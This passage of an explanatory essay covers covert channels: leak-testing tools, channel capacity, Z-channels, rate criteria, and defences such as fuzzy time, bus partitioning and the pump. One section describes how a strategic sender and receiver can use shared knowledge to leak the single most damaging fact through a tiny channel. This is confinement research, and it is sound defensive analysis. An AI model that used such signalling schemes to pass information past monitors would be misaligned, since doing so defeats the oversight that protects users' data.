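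In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) developed a tool that looks for such leaks by running random programs. They tested the boundaries between an operating system's kernel and a user's program, between two users' programs, between a host computer and a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on it), and between two virtual machines. They treated one side of each boundary as the victim and the other as the attacker.

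The tool runs each random program many times, changing the victim's data. It also runs the program in a model that predicts what the attacker should be able to learn. The model allows some leakage because real systems do. The attacker may learn which memory addresses the victim used and which path it took through its code, but nothing else. If two sets of victim data produce the same prediction, the attacker's measurements should also be the same.

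Suppose the victim stores a 5 at some address in one run and a 9 at the same address in another. The model predicts no difference in the attacker's measurements, because the address and the path are unchanged. If the measurements differ consistently, the processor has leaked something about the stored value.

Noise also makes measurements differ, so Oleksenko and colleagues compared sets of measurements with a statistical test. They took 15 measurements for each set of data and, if these suggested a leak, increased the number in stages to 320. The tool reported a leak only if the difference persisted.

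The researchers tested three Intel and three AMD processors in 304 campaigns, which took 88 machine-days and ran almost 30 million programs. They found four new leaks and all six known types that their set-up could detect. The most serious new leak let one virtual machine on an AMD processor read, one bit at a time, data that another had recently used. Another let a user's program recover values that the kernel had recently stored. The other two exposed information of little value, and AMD did not plan to fix them, although they contradicted the company's earlier statement that its processors did not have this type of leak.

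Bursts of noise caused the study's only two false alarms. A test on a real processor avoids formal flows because a flow that can't happen has no effect to measure. But random testing can miss a real leak. When Oleksenko and colleagues repeated the successful experiments with different random programs, the tool failed to find the known leak in 4% of the runs. They also acknowledged that they may have missed other leaks, because some had taken so many measurements to find.

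The results are weaker evidence about confinement than about honest victims. The tool discards any difference that comes from the addresses the victim used, because the model permits it. An honest program may reveal little in this way, but Lampson's service could choose its addresses to encode the customer's data. A processor that passed every test could therefore still have a covert channel between two cooperating programs.

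### What the model leaves out

Murali and colleagues explain that a model used for testing produces false alarms if it is too strict about what may leak, and causes the tests to miss real leaks if it is too permissive. They also note that several of these tools assume the signal passes through the cache. To look for leaks through other parts of the processor, such as the tables it uses to predict which data a program will need, someone has to build a new model by hand.

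Oleksenko and colleagues list several things they did not test, including memory shared between the two sides and attacks that train the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions a program will run next. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a leak that relies on such training. According to Openwall's summary (2025), the branch predictor on all of AMD's Zen processors fails to distinguish a host from its virtual machines.

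Like these tests, a proof can miss a channel that runs through a part of the machine its model omits, such as a disk quota, a running time or a branch predictor. This is so even though a proof, unlike a test, covers every state in its model, however many there are. Millen could have added the quota to his model only if he had already known that it mattered. With the quota included, the proof would have failed until Schiller changed the kernel.

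## Measuring a leak, and why a slow one can matter

Removing a covert channel usually has drawbacks, so someone has to decide whether the channel leaks enough to justify them. The US government has long based this decision on the rate of the leak. *SC-31*, which CSF Tools reproduces from the government's current catalogue of security controls, still requires developers to estimate the "maximum bandwidth" of the covert channels they find.

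In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) objected to the word "bandwidth", which engineers already use for the range of frequencies a signal occupies. They preferred Shannon's term, "capacity", but argued that a designer cannot tell from capacity alone whether a system is safe, even when the figure is correct.

### Capacity per unit of time

If all of a channel's signals take equally long, an analyst can work out the capacity in bits per signal and multiply it by the number of signals per second. In a timing channel, some signals take longer than others. The sender then has to consider how long each signal occupies the channel as well as how much it tells the receiver. For a channel that behaves in the same way each time, the capacity per unit of time is

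C = max I(X; Y) / E(T)

Here X is the signal sent and Y the signal received. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between them, in bits per signal, and E(T) is the average time a signal takes. The sender can't control the noise, but he can choose how often to use each signal. The maximum is the highest ratio he can reach this way.

Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, applied this to a processor that alternates between two queues, taking one job from each. The receiver puts a job in one queue and times it. If the other queue is empty, the job takes one tick (any convenient unit of time), which stands for 0. If the sender has put a job there, the receiver's job takes two ticks, which stands for 1.

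If nobody else uses the machine, there is no noise, and the capacity depends only on how many different messages fit into a given time. A message that lasts *t* ticks starts with either a 0, which leaves *t* − 1 ticks for the rest, or a 1, which leaves *t* − 2. So the number of possible messages is the sum of the numbers for *t* − 1 and *t* − 2 ticks. For one to six ticks, the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13.

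In the long run, each extra tick multiplies the number of messages by the same factor. A channel that carries C bits per tick has a factor of 2^C, so C must satisfy

2^(−C) + 2^(−2C) = 1

The factor that solves this equation is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. Its base-2 logarithm is about 0.69, so the channel carries about 0.69 bits per tick.

To reach this rate, the sender has to use the shorter signal about 62% of the time. Each signal then carries 0.96 bits and takes 1.38 ticks on average. If the sender used both signals equally often, each would carry a full bit but take 1.5 ticks on average, and the rate would be 0.67 bits per tick.

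The difference is small here, but it grows as the times move apart. If the signals take 1 and 30 ticks, the best sender uses the short one 92% of the time and sends about 0.12 bits per tick. Using both equally would send only 0.065. This matters because a common shortcut for estimating capacity is to assume that senders use 0s and 1s equally often. The National Computer Security Center tested the shortcut on a channel in Secure Xenix that depends on whether a table of files is full, and got 47.3 bits per second, compared with 47.6 from the exact method. The Center warned that the two methods can differ significantly once a designer has slowed down some of the system's responses but not others, for example by delaying only error messages.

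Moskowitz and colleagues found the same kind of channel in a token ring, a network whose stations may transmit only while they hold a special message called the token. Suppose a ring has three stations, at low, medium and high secrecy levels, and the medium station may send messages to the high one but not to the low one. The token takes three units of time to go round when nobody transmits, and six when the medium station sends the high one a message. The low station can time the token and read a bit from each round. These signals take three times as long as signals of one and two units, so the capacity is a third of 0.69, or 0.23 bits per unit of time.

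### Noise that affects only one signal

Now suppose that an innocent third user sometimes adds a job to the sender's queue. This noise can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. If the sender leaves the queue empty to send a 0, the extra job makes the receiver's job take two ticks, and he reads a 1. If the sender is sending a 1, the receiver's job already takes two ticks, so the extra job changes nothing.

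Engineers call this a Z-channel, after the shape of its diagram. Let *q* be the probability that a 0 arrives as a 1, and let *p* = 1 − *q*. If both signals take equally long, the capacity in bits per signal is

C = log₂(1 + *p* × *q*^(*q*/*p*))

If the third user interferes half the time, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, so the product is 0.25 and the capacity is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits per signal. By contrast, a channel that misreads each signal half the time has no capacity. The Z-channel still works because a quick reply can only mean 0, and some quick replies get through.

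When the two signals take one and two ticks, noise and timing both affect the rate. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity then comes from an equation much like the one for the noiseless channel:

*p* × *q*^(*q*/*p*) × 2^(−C) + 2^(−2C) = 1

With *p* and *q* at 0.5, the solution is about 0.18 bits per tick. The third user has reduced the rate by about three quarters, from 0.69, without knowing that the channel exists. A designer can also add such noise on purpose, but everyone then waits longer. Moskowitz and Kang considered doing this for a database in which any user can block an update.

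The size of an effect is a poor guide to how much it leaks. Suppose the third user interferes 99% of the time. Long replies then follow every 1 and 99% of 0s, a difference of one percentage point, and the capacity is about 0.0053 bits per signal. On a channel that misreads each signal 49% of the time, a given reading is two percentage points more likely after one signal than after the other, but the capacity is only 0.00029 bits per signal. The first channel carries about 18 times as much because a quick reply proves that a 0 was sent, while no single reading on the second channel proves which signal was sent.

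### Why a faint signal gets through

Lampson was relying on Shannon's coding theorem when he said that any nonzero effect on the system could carry a message reliably. By that theorem, a sender transmitting at any rate below a channel's capacity can make the chance of an error as small as he likes by using a long enough code.

The obvious way to overcome noise is to repeat each bit. Suppose the receiver misreads 40% of the signals. If the sender sends each bit 101 times and the receiver takes the majority, about 2% of the bits come out wrong. With 401 copies, about 2 in 100,000 do. But more repetition lowers the transmission rate, which must approach zero for the error rate to approach zero. Before Shannon, it was natural to assume this tradeoff was unavoidable.

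Shannon showed that it isn't, by coding many bits together. Suppose the sender transmits a block of 10,000 signals over the same channel. About 4,000 of them will arrive wrong, and those errors can fall in roughly 2^9,710 ways, so each block has about that many likely results. There are 2^10,000 possible results altogether, which leaves room for about 2^290 blocks whose likely results hardly overlap.

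The two parties agree on a list of slightly fewer than 2^290 blocks, each 10,000 signals long and standing for a different message. The receiver looks for the block on the list that differs from the one he received in about 4,000 places. Shannon proved that even a random list will nearly always work. With longer blocks, the share of errors stays closer to 40%, so the receiver is less likely to pick the wrong block. But the rate stays near 290 bits per 10,000 signals, or 0.029 bits per signal, which is the channel's capacity.

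Lampson's claim follows from this. If the service can change the probabilities of what its owner observes, even slightly, the capacity is above zero and some code will get the message through. Others soon supplied the practical codes that Shannon's proof lacked. *Error-Free Coding* (Elias, 1954) described simple procedures for sending information at a steady rate over a noisy channel. The receiver can make the chance of an error as small as they like without consulting the sender.

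"Reliably" here allows a tiny risk of error. Shannon, in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel*, defined a separate quantity for the rate at which a sender can communicate with no chance of error. That rate is zero when the receiver may misread either signal as the other, since any block of signals could then turn into any other. This hardly matters to a thief, for whom a one-in-a-billion chance of error is practically the same as none.

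Lampson's proviso needs more care, because a sender can affect a machine without affecting any probabilities. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, imagined a machine with two states, 0 and 1, that three users can flip from one to the other. The sender flips it or leaves it alone, and the receiver then looks at the state. Suppose the third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times, and the receiver doesn't know which. The state is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the sender did, so the capacity is exactly zero even though every flip by the sender changes the machine.

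This changes if the third user is even slightly predictable. If he makes an even number of flips 60% of the time, the capacity is 0.029 bits per look. If he tells the receiver what he did, the capacity rises to one bit per look. Millen concluded that the capacity of a covert channel can vary widely with what other people on the system do. He also pointed out that in all three cases this machine fails noninterference, the test that deletes the sender's inputs and checks whether the receiver's outputs change. He therefore called the test pessimistic, since it in effect assumes that the receiver may know or control everyone else's inputs.

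The National Computer Security Center also takes the pessimistic view, requiring analysts in its guide to estimate each channel's rate as if the sender and receiver had the machine to themselves. This is sensible for a customer who can't choose the machine's other users, because their noise protects her only while they are working.

In its basic form, the coding theorem also assumes that the channel behaves the same way from one signal to the next, which a real channel may not do. If more people log in and the share of misread signals rises from 40% to 45%, the capacity falls from 0.029 to 0.007 bits per signal, and a message coded for the lower error rate arrives garbled. The theorem guarantees low error rates only for long blocks, which take time to send. At one signal a second, a block of 10,000 signals lasts nearly three hours, and the receiver can't reliably decode it until most of it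 has arrived.

### A channel with no capacity that still leaks

Capacity is a long-run rate, so it can mislead about short messages. Moskowitz and Kang showed this with a noiseless channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. If the first bit takes one tick, four bits take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 ticks, and *n* bits take 2^*n* − 1. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity is zero, even though a four-bit message gets through in 15 ticks.

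The table shows how this works out if there are 1,000 ticks in a second.

| Bits sent | Ticks | Average bits per tick | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.015 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.0098 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.000019 | 17 minutes |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | 0.000000004 | 99 days |

Each of these bits arrives without error. Nobody could use the channel to steal a long file, but it could reveal which of 16 diagnoses a patient has before anyone noticed that the program was running. Moskowitz and Kang's other example, a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards, also has a capacity of zero.

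These examples don't contradict the coding theorem, because neither channel behaves the same way from one use to the next. They are artificial, but real systems have channels of the second kind. The National Computer Security Center calls a channel transient if it transfers a fixed amount of data and then disappears. It notes that capacity calculations normally apply only to channels that can run indefinitely, and that a transient channel is still a threat if the fixed amount is large.

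Capacity can also exaggerate the danger. If the receiver misreads 40% of the signals, the channel has a capacity of one bit per 34 signals, but only long messages can approach that rate. To send a single bit with 99% accuracy, the sender has to repeat it about 130 times.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. The people responsible for a system specify a tolerable leak by the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to leak, and the fidelity with which it arrives. They might decide that no program may leak a 10-bit message within a week with more than 60% accuracy. They can tighten these limits if the system starts to handle more sensitive data.

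The criterion specifies what to measure, but Moskowitz and Kang did not say where to set the limits or how to calculate whether a given channel meets them. Fidelity is especially hard to judge. Suppose a 512-bit encryption key leaks with 1% of its bits wrong, or about five, and the thief doesn't know which. There are only about 290 billion ways to choose five bits out of 512, so a computer can try them all if the thief has an encrypted message to test them on. A leak with 99% fidelity is then almost as bad as a perfect one. In a table of salaries, by contrast, the same error rate might make some entries useless while leaving the rest intact.

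### Keys and satellite images

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria, which Moskowitz and Kang wanted to supplement, use only a channel's rate to assess it. According to *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, rates above 100 bits per second are high, and rates below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second.

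A program could send a 512-bit key in 8 minutes and 32 seconds at 1 bit per second, or in about 85 minutes at 0.1 bits per second. Many keys stay in use for much longer than that, so a channel that the Department considered acceptable could reveal a key while the key still protected data.

The Department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it leaked as fast as an ordinary device could print. It accepted rates below 1 bit per second because slow channels were deeply built into most systems and would be expensive to slow further. Neither reason depends on what a leak would reveal. The first is also badly out of date, because modern devices produce billions of bits per second, as Carrara (2016) points out in *Air-Gap Covert Channels*.

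The National Computer Security Center acknowledged in 1993 that no specific policy justified the two lower limits. It gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data. In one, a system generates 64-bit keys that each last for an eight-hour working session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes and is exposed for most of the session. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would expire before the last bit arrived.

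In the other example, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 by 512 points at 8 bits per point, or about 2.1 million bits. Even at 10,000 bits per second, a program needs about three and a half minutes to leak one image, and in an hour it leaks less than 0.2% of the collection. The Center judged this threat negligible. It was prepared to tolerate a rate for the images five million times the one it suggested for the keys.

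*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) generalizes this contrast. The security of a fixed-source system depends on a small, fixed amount of information, such as a key, and fails once that amount has leaked. A continuous-source system produces sensitive information all the time, and its security fails only if information leaks faster than a certain rate. Carrara's examples of continuous sources include organizations that publish their secrets after a while, such as companies that file for patents. A slow leak does them little harm, because most of the information is public by the time it leaks.

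Carrara considers capacity the right measure for continuous sources, because they involve long messages and long periods. For fixed sources he prefers the small message criterion. A fixed secret needs a limit on the total that leaks during its lifetime, and limiting the rate achieves this only if the secret also has a limited lifetime, for example because keys change often.

The distinction depends on what the thief wants as well as on the system. The Center's calculation assumes that he wants whole satellite images, which come from a continuous source. But a program that can read the images could instead work out whether a country's wheat harvest has failed. That is a fixed secret of one bit, and a channel running at 10,000 bits per second could send it in a ten-thousandth of a second.

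### When one bit does the harm

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt made this kind of selection the basis of what he calls the strategic confinement problem. He starts from the guarantee a customer still has when she can't close a covert channel, which is that the service cannot leak more than the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages sent through it. This limit on information implies a limit on harm only under further assumptions.

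Suppose a customer's record contains 10,000 bits, one of which shows whether she has a certain disease, and the service can leak only one bit. If it leaks a bit at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing her diagnosis, but if it chooses the diagnosis bit, it reveals her diagnosis every time, even though the one-bit limit is the same.

The choice is useful to the owner only if he knows which question the bit answers. Telling him which of the 10,000 bits the service was sending would take more than 13 further bits. Schroeder de Witt argues that strategic parties, who can reason about a message's effects and share enough knowledge of the world to coordinate, can avoid sending these extra bits. He draws on the idea of a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. If the service and its owner both know that a diagnosis is the most damaging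 item in a medical record, both can take the bit to be about the diagnosis, and the channel has to carry only a yes or a no.

He anticipates the reply that this is merely data compression, which Lampson's analysis already allowed for. He accepts that shared knowledge works like a codebook the parties had from the start. But he is concerned about how the parties choose what to keep, since they keep whatever will do the most harm.

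Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on bits supports a limit on harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't have enough in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

As he stresses, the old guarantee still holds in every case, so a one-bit channel carries one bit however clever the sender is. The guarantee also still limits harm that is spread over many bits. If a thief needs most of a 50-million-bit engineering drawing to build anything, a channel that leaks a thousand bits does almost no damage, and halving its capacity halves what the thief gets.

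The idea that a leak's harm may not match its size in bits is also not new. Moskowitz and Kang warned in 1994 that capacity is not a sufficient measure for a message that is short and very sensitive. Schroeder de Witt cites research on quantitative information flow, which measures a leak by what an adversary gains from it. In that research, as he describes it, the analyst specifies beforehand what the adversary values. He is concerned with parties that work out for themselves what is valuable, perhaps arriving at a fact that the analyst never thought to protect.

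A customer has little reason to assume that the sender is not strategic if the program's owner is hostile, because the owner can write even a simple program to pick out the fact he wants. The assumption is more plausible for an honest program that leaks by accident.

The condition about common knowledge matters because a single bit can answer only a question that both parties already have in mind. If the most damaging fact is a diagnosis for one customer, a bankruptcy for another and a secret adoption for a third, the owner can't tell from a "yes" which of them he has learnt. To pick out one of a thousand possible facts, the service has to send about ten more bits. A limit of a few bits therefore restricts the harm when the most damaging fact varies between customers, but not when it is the same kind of fact for nearly everyone.

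That leaves the condition on capacity, which a customer can in principle meet without knowing anything about the service, but which is very strict. If one customer in a hundred has a disease, the total leak for each customer would have to stay below 0.081 bits, the entropy of the diagnosis.

Even this condition doesn't protect any particular patient, although it ensures that the owner can't learn every customer's diagnosis. Suppose the service has one chance to signal each diagnosis through the shared processor. It submits no job if the customer has the disease and submits one if she doesn't. Other users fill the queue 86% of the time. The Z-channel formula gives a capacity of 0.078 bits, which is below the entropy of the diagnosis. But a quick reply occurs only if the customer is ill, and 14% of ill customers produce one, so the owner learns their diagnosis with certainty.

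Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which seems closer to what a customer needs. In Moskowitz and Kang's terms, this is a small message criterion for a one-bit message, with the permitted fidelity only slightly better than a guess.

Limiting a channel's rate is a poor way to meet such a requirement, because the total leaked grows for as long as the program runs. The Defense Department didn't ask systems to record the use of channels slower than 0.1 bits per second. A channel running at a hundredth of that rate can carry 0.081 bits in 81 seconds.

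## Reducing capacity with noise and delay

A designer who can't close a covert channel may still be able to slow it down. Written out in full, the formula for capacity per unit of time is

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T)

H(X) is the entropy of the sender's signals, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about them that remains after the receiver has seen the result. Noise increases H(X|Y), so each signal conveys less. Delay increases E(T), the average time a signal takes. But honest users share the machine with the sender, so they usually suffer the same noise and delay. Moskowitz and Kang warn that a designer who thinks only of security may end up with a "secure brick".

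### A vote that anyone can block

Moskowitz and Kang worked out the downside of noise for a database that keeps copies of the same data at several secrecy levels. If a user at the lowest level, whom they call Low, wants to change an item, every user with a higher copy has to agree. The database uses two-phase commit, which first collects the votes and then either makes the change everywhere or abandons it. A trusted program counts the votes and sends Low only the result.

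A Trojan horse at a higher level, called High, can signal through its vote. It sends a 1 by voting against the update, which then always fails, and a 0 by voting for the update, which succeeds only if everyone else also votes for it. Suppose there are 13 other users, each of whom votes against with probability *p*, and every attempt takes one tick. A 0 then arrives correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^13 and otherwise turns into a 1. This is a Z-channel, since noise can change only a 0.

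If nobody else ever objects, *p* is 0 and the channel carries one bit per tick. The system can add noise by making users' votes fail at random. At *p* = 0.2, the calculation runs as follows:

- A 0 gets through with probability 0.8^13, or 0.055.
- It turns into a 1 with probability 0.945.
- The Z-channel formula gives log₂(1 + 0.055 × 0.945^(0.945/0.055)), or about 0.03 bits per tick.

To find the delay to honest updates, Moskowitz and Kang assumed that there is no Trojan horse and all 15 users, including Low and High, vote against with probability *p*. An honest update then succeeds with probability 0.8^15, or 0.035. Low has to try 1/0.035 times on average, which takes about 28 ticks.

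| Chance that each user votes against | Capacity (bits per tick) | Average wait for an honest update (ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 211 |

Capacity falls roughly as fast as an honest user's wait grows, because a unanimous vote both sends the thief a 0 and completes an honest user's update. At *p* = 0.3, the thief still gets a bit about every 194 ticks, and an honest user waits longer than that for a single update.

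### Delays that honest users rarely meet

Noise and delay disrupt legitimate programs less if they affect something those programs seldom use. Some channels depend on the error message a program receives when a disk or table is full. The National Computer Security Center suggests delaying only that message, since such errors are rare unless someone is using the channel.

If both replies normally take one tick, delaying the error message by 29 ticks produces the channel described earlier, with signals of 1 and 30 ticks, and reduces the capacity from 1 bit per tick to 0.12. Delaying both replies by 29 ticks would reduce it to 0.033, but every legitimate request would take 30 times as long.

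Many systems number programs in the order they start, so a receiver can start two programs and check whether their numbers are consecutive. If they aren't, the sender has started one in between. The Center estimates this channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. A kernel can add noise by picking unused numbers at random, which makes the rate negligible without noticeably slowing the machine.

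Other measures slow the system more. Dummy programs that change shared variables at random can cut a typical channel's rate by up to about 75%, but they take up processor time. A delay deep inside the kernel may affect several channels, and it has to be long enough for the fastest, so some requests wait longer than they need to. The Center therefore recommends delays that an administrator can adjust. Millen describes a system with a single setting that adds a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call. The administrator can slow the channels as much as he likes, but this also slows everyone's programs.

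### Fuzzy time

Channels that run through hardware are often much faster. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes one that uses the bus, the connection through which several processors reach a shared memory. Each millisecond, the sender sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests or a 0 by making none. The receiver makes requests constantly and counts how many the bus completes. This gives 1,000 bits per second, and Wei-Ming Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, reported that the channel could run faster.

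Hu's remedy was fuzzy time, which makes every clock available to a program noisy, so the receiver can't tell whether the system ran slowly or normally during a given millisecond. Digital built fuzzy time into its VAX security kernel, which divided one computer into several virtual machines and was meant to earn the highest US government security rating.

The kernel intercepts every event that could serve as a clock, such as a timer signal or a notice that a disk has finished a task. It holds these events and delivers them to the program together at random moments, about 20 milliseconds apart on average. The kernel also updates the program's time of day only at these moments, rounded to the nearest tenth of a second. The program still receives every event, but after an unpredictable delay.

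The receiver on the bus now gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. The sender can try to encode more in each reading by using several levels of traffic, but doubling the number of levels adds at most one bit per reading. The sender also can't detect when each reading starts and ends, because every processor has its own fuzzy clock. Hu reported that the channel carried less than 10 bits per second under fuzzy time, and that the technique used 5% to 6% of the processor's time in tests with several programs running.

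Gray considered fuzzy time an excellent idea but questioned both figures. Hu's team had timed an attack they wrote, which gives only a lower limit on the channel's capacity because a better attack might be faster. To calculate the capacity, Gray would have had to find the sender's best strategy, and even in a tenth of a second the sender can choose among 2^100 sequences of signals. His later paper, *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* (1993), describes a way to calculate an upper limit under weaker assumptions.

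Trostle (1993) analysed a model of an operating system with fuzzy time and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. He suggested redesigning the scheduler to close or narrow the channel. His prediction suggests that 10 bits per second was not a safe limit for the whole system. It is consistent with Hu's measurement, which was for one attack on the bus.

The 5% to 6% figure measures how much work the machine completes, but Gray pointed out that users may also care how quickly it responds. Each disk request waits for one fuzzy tick and its reply waits for another, so a database that makes many requests could become much slower. A program that controls machinery might not run at all if it needs an accurate clock.

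The kernel would also have to blur the timing of shared memory. Otherwise the receiver could tell the sender when its own ticks arrive, and the two could synchronize again. Military rules allow this communication if the receiver is at the lower level. Fuzzy time also needs over 1,400 random bits per second. To produce them fast enough, Digital's designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator, and anyone who could predict its output could undo much of the protection.

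Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, revisited the idea for cloud computing, where one customer's virtual machine may spy on another's through a shared cache. They noted that it was unclear whether fuzzy time could work on modern processors, which give programs a counter of processor cycles.

### Partitioning a bus at random

Gray's own method, probabilistic partitioning, leaves programs with an accurate clock and changes how they share the bus. Every 10 milliseconds, a generator sends one random bit to all the controllers that connect the processors to the bus. If the bit is 1, the processors compete for the bus as usual. If it is 0, each processor gets a fixed share of the time, and any time that processor doesn't use is wasted.

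The bus completes the processors' requests at a speed that depends on its mode. When each processor has a fixed share of the bus, the receiver completes the same number of requests whatever the sender does, so nothing leaks. When the processors compete for the bus, the receiver can tell from its number of completed requests how heavily the sender is using it.

Gray assumed that the receiver could distinguish 100 levels of traffic, or about 6.6 bits, in each interval. There are 100 intervals a second, so the capacity is about 660 bits per second if the processors always compete. The capacity is proportional, or very nearly so, to the share of intervals in which they compete. The table applies his formulas to a machine with four processors.

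| Intervals with competition | Capacity (bits per second) | Most of the bus that one processor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 664 | 100% |
| 50% | 331 | 62.5% |
| 10% | 66 | 32.5% |
| 1.5% | 10 | 26% |
| 0% | 0 | 25% |

The designer has to fix the shares 98.5% of the time to get the channel down to 10 bits per second. Fixing them permanently would close the channel, and each processor would lose only about one more percentage point of the bus. Randomness is therefore useful to a designer who can tolerate a fairly fast leak, but one who can't might as well close the channel completely.

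Fixed shares don't reduce the total work the bus can do if every processor is busy. But when some processors are idle, a processor that needs more than its share can't use theirs. Gray's method also requires special hardware and protects only the bus, whereas fuzzy time is implemented in software and slows every timing channel on the machine.

### The pump

Military rules allow messages from a low level (Low) to a high one (High), but the acknowledgements travel the other way. Two standard methods avoid acknowledgements. High can read messages from Low's memory, or Low can write them into High's memory without a reply. Either way, Low has no way to detect whether a message arrived, so it may delete one that High hasn't read or keep sending to a program that has crashed.

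An ordinary network solves this with a buffer that stores a limited number of messages and, while it has room, acknowledges each one at once. When the buffer is full, Low has to wait until High removes a message, and a Trojan horse can choose how long that takes. If it uses delays of one and two units of time, the channel carries 0.69 bits per unit, like the processor with two queues. With more delays, the rate can approach one bit per unit.

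Kang and Moskowitz of the Naval Research Laboratory proposed a device for this problem in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993). The pump stores messages from Low and passes them to High. Low receives only acknowledgements, each of which the pump delays by a random amount. The pump adjusts the average delay to match the average time High has recently taken to accept a message.

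If a Trojan horse stops accepting messages to fill the buffer, the average response time rises and the pump slows Low down, which makes the buffer harder to fill. A single slow response changes the average only slightly, so the Trojan horse can't use it to send a clear signal. The random delays also have no fixed maximum. If they had one, High could hold a message longer than that, and Low would know for certain that the delay was deliberate.

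Kang and Moskowitz calculated that a pump with room for *n* messages reduces the worst-case capacity to less than 1/*n* of its ordinary value, provided the average covers at least *n* responses. If an acknowledgement takes at least a millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. High could also signal by shifting the average itself. Kang and Moskowitz didn't prove the limit for this strategy and wrote only that they felt it still held.

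When there is no Trojan horse, the pump slows Low very little on average, because Low can't keep sending faster than High accepts messages anyway. In the database, by contrast, every failed vote wastes an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The pump does delay short bursts of messages, because it makes Low send them at High's usual pace, while an ordinary buffer with plenty of room would accept them immediately.

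### How slow is slow enough

Noise and delay still leave a channel with some data rate, which developers could compare with the Orange Book's figures of 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second. According to *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a system can record the use of remaining channels of 1 bit per second or more without hurting performance.

Recording the use of a channel is difficult because, according to the National Computer Security Center, the same system call can set a shared variable at one moment and read it at another, and ordinary logs don't show which variable a call affected. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell a sender from a receiver, or either from an honest program. Even an auditor who detects a channel may be unable to read the message, because the sender may have encrypted it. The criteria required only that a system be able to record the use of storage channels, so an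 administrator could leave recording switched off.

Millen found it hard to regard 100 bits per second as high when hardware channels such as the bus carry thousands and are nearly unavoidable. He stressed that the figures, which officials kept revising, were guidelines, not requirements. However, developers seeking the higher ratings had to search for covert channels and estimate their rates.

Current US rules set no figure for channel rates. Under SC-31, a control from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organization chooses whether to analyse storage channels, timing channels or both. CSF Tools lists three optional additions, which cover testing which channels an attacker could actually use, reducing their rates to values the organization chooses, and measuring them in normal operation. SC-31 isn't in NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact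 systems, so it applies only if an organization adds it. NIST considers the analysis worthwhile where information might cross between security domains, for example in a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks.

There is little public evidence on how often attackers use covert channels. In an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Millen told Luke Muehlhauser that his only evidence of real attacks before 1999 was a workshop remark by Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center. Morris said there had been some but gave no details. Victims may never notice such a theft, because the original data stay where they were. Millen also thought that formal definitions of security were too strict because they forbade leaking even a fraction of a bit. He cared more about whether an attacker could set up a channel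 that works repeatedly and yields a large amount of information. That standard is reasonable for large files but less so for something as short as a diagnosis or a key.

### Are covert channels here to stay?

Moskowitz and Kang argued that designers can never completely eliminate covert channels from many practical high-assurance systems, meaning systems that must be secure, reliable and fast at once. They called this a hypothesis at the start of the paper. In the conclusion they dropped the words "many" and "practical", but their examples support only the narrower claim.

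In a payroll system, for example, a low-level program sends a secret program a request to pay an employee, and the secret program looks up the hours worked in a low-level record. The low-level program must wait for the secret program to finish before resetting the hours to zero, so the secret program can send it a signal by varying when it reports that it is done.

Other researchers had proposed a solution without this channel. A filter answers the low-level program immediately and blocks any reply from the secret one. The system also keeps old versions of the hours, so the secret program can still read the right figure after the reset. Moskowitz and Kang objected that storage is limited, so the system eventually has to delete old versions, and it can't check whether the secret program still needs them. If the request to pay gets lost, the low-level program isn't notified and resets the hours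 of an employee who hasn't been paid.

If High can stop accepting messages while Low keeps sending them, any finite buffer eventually fills. The system must then either lose a message or let Low notice the delay, so no design can combine limited storage, guaranteed delivery and complete secrecy under those conditions. Similarly, if High can veto Low's updates, Low learns something about High from whether they succeed.

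But a designer can change the conditions. A payroll office could buy enough storage for several years of timesheets, limit how many messages Low may send, or accept an occasional lost payment that a clerk has to correct. A database could deny High a veto and let its copy fall out of date. Moskowitz and Kang cite a result by Mathur and Keefe that secrecy can conflict with atomicity, the guarantee that an update happens completely or not at all. This conflict also arises only if updates spanning several secrecy levels must be atomic.

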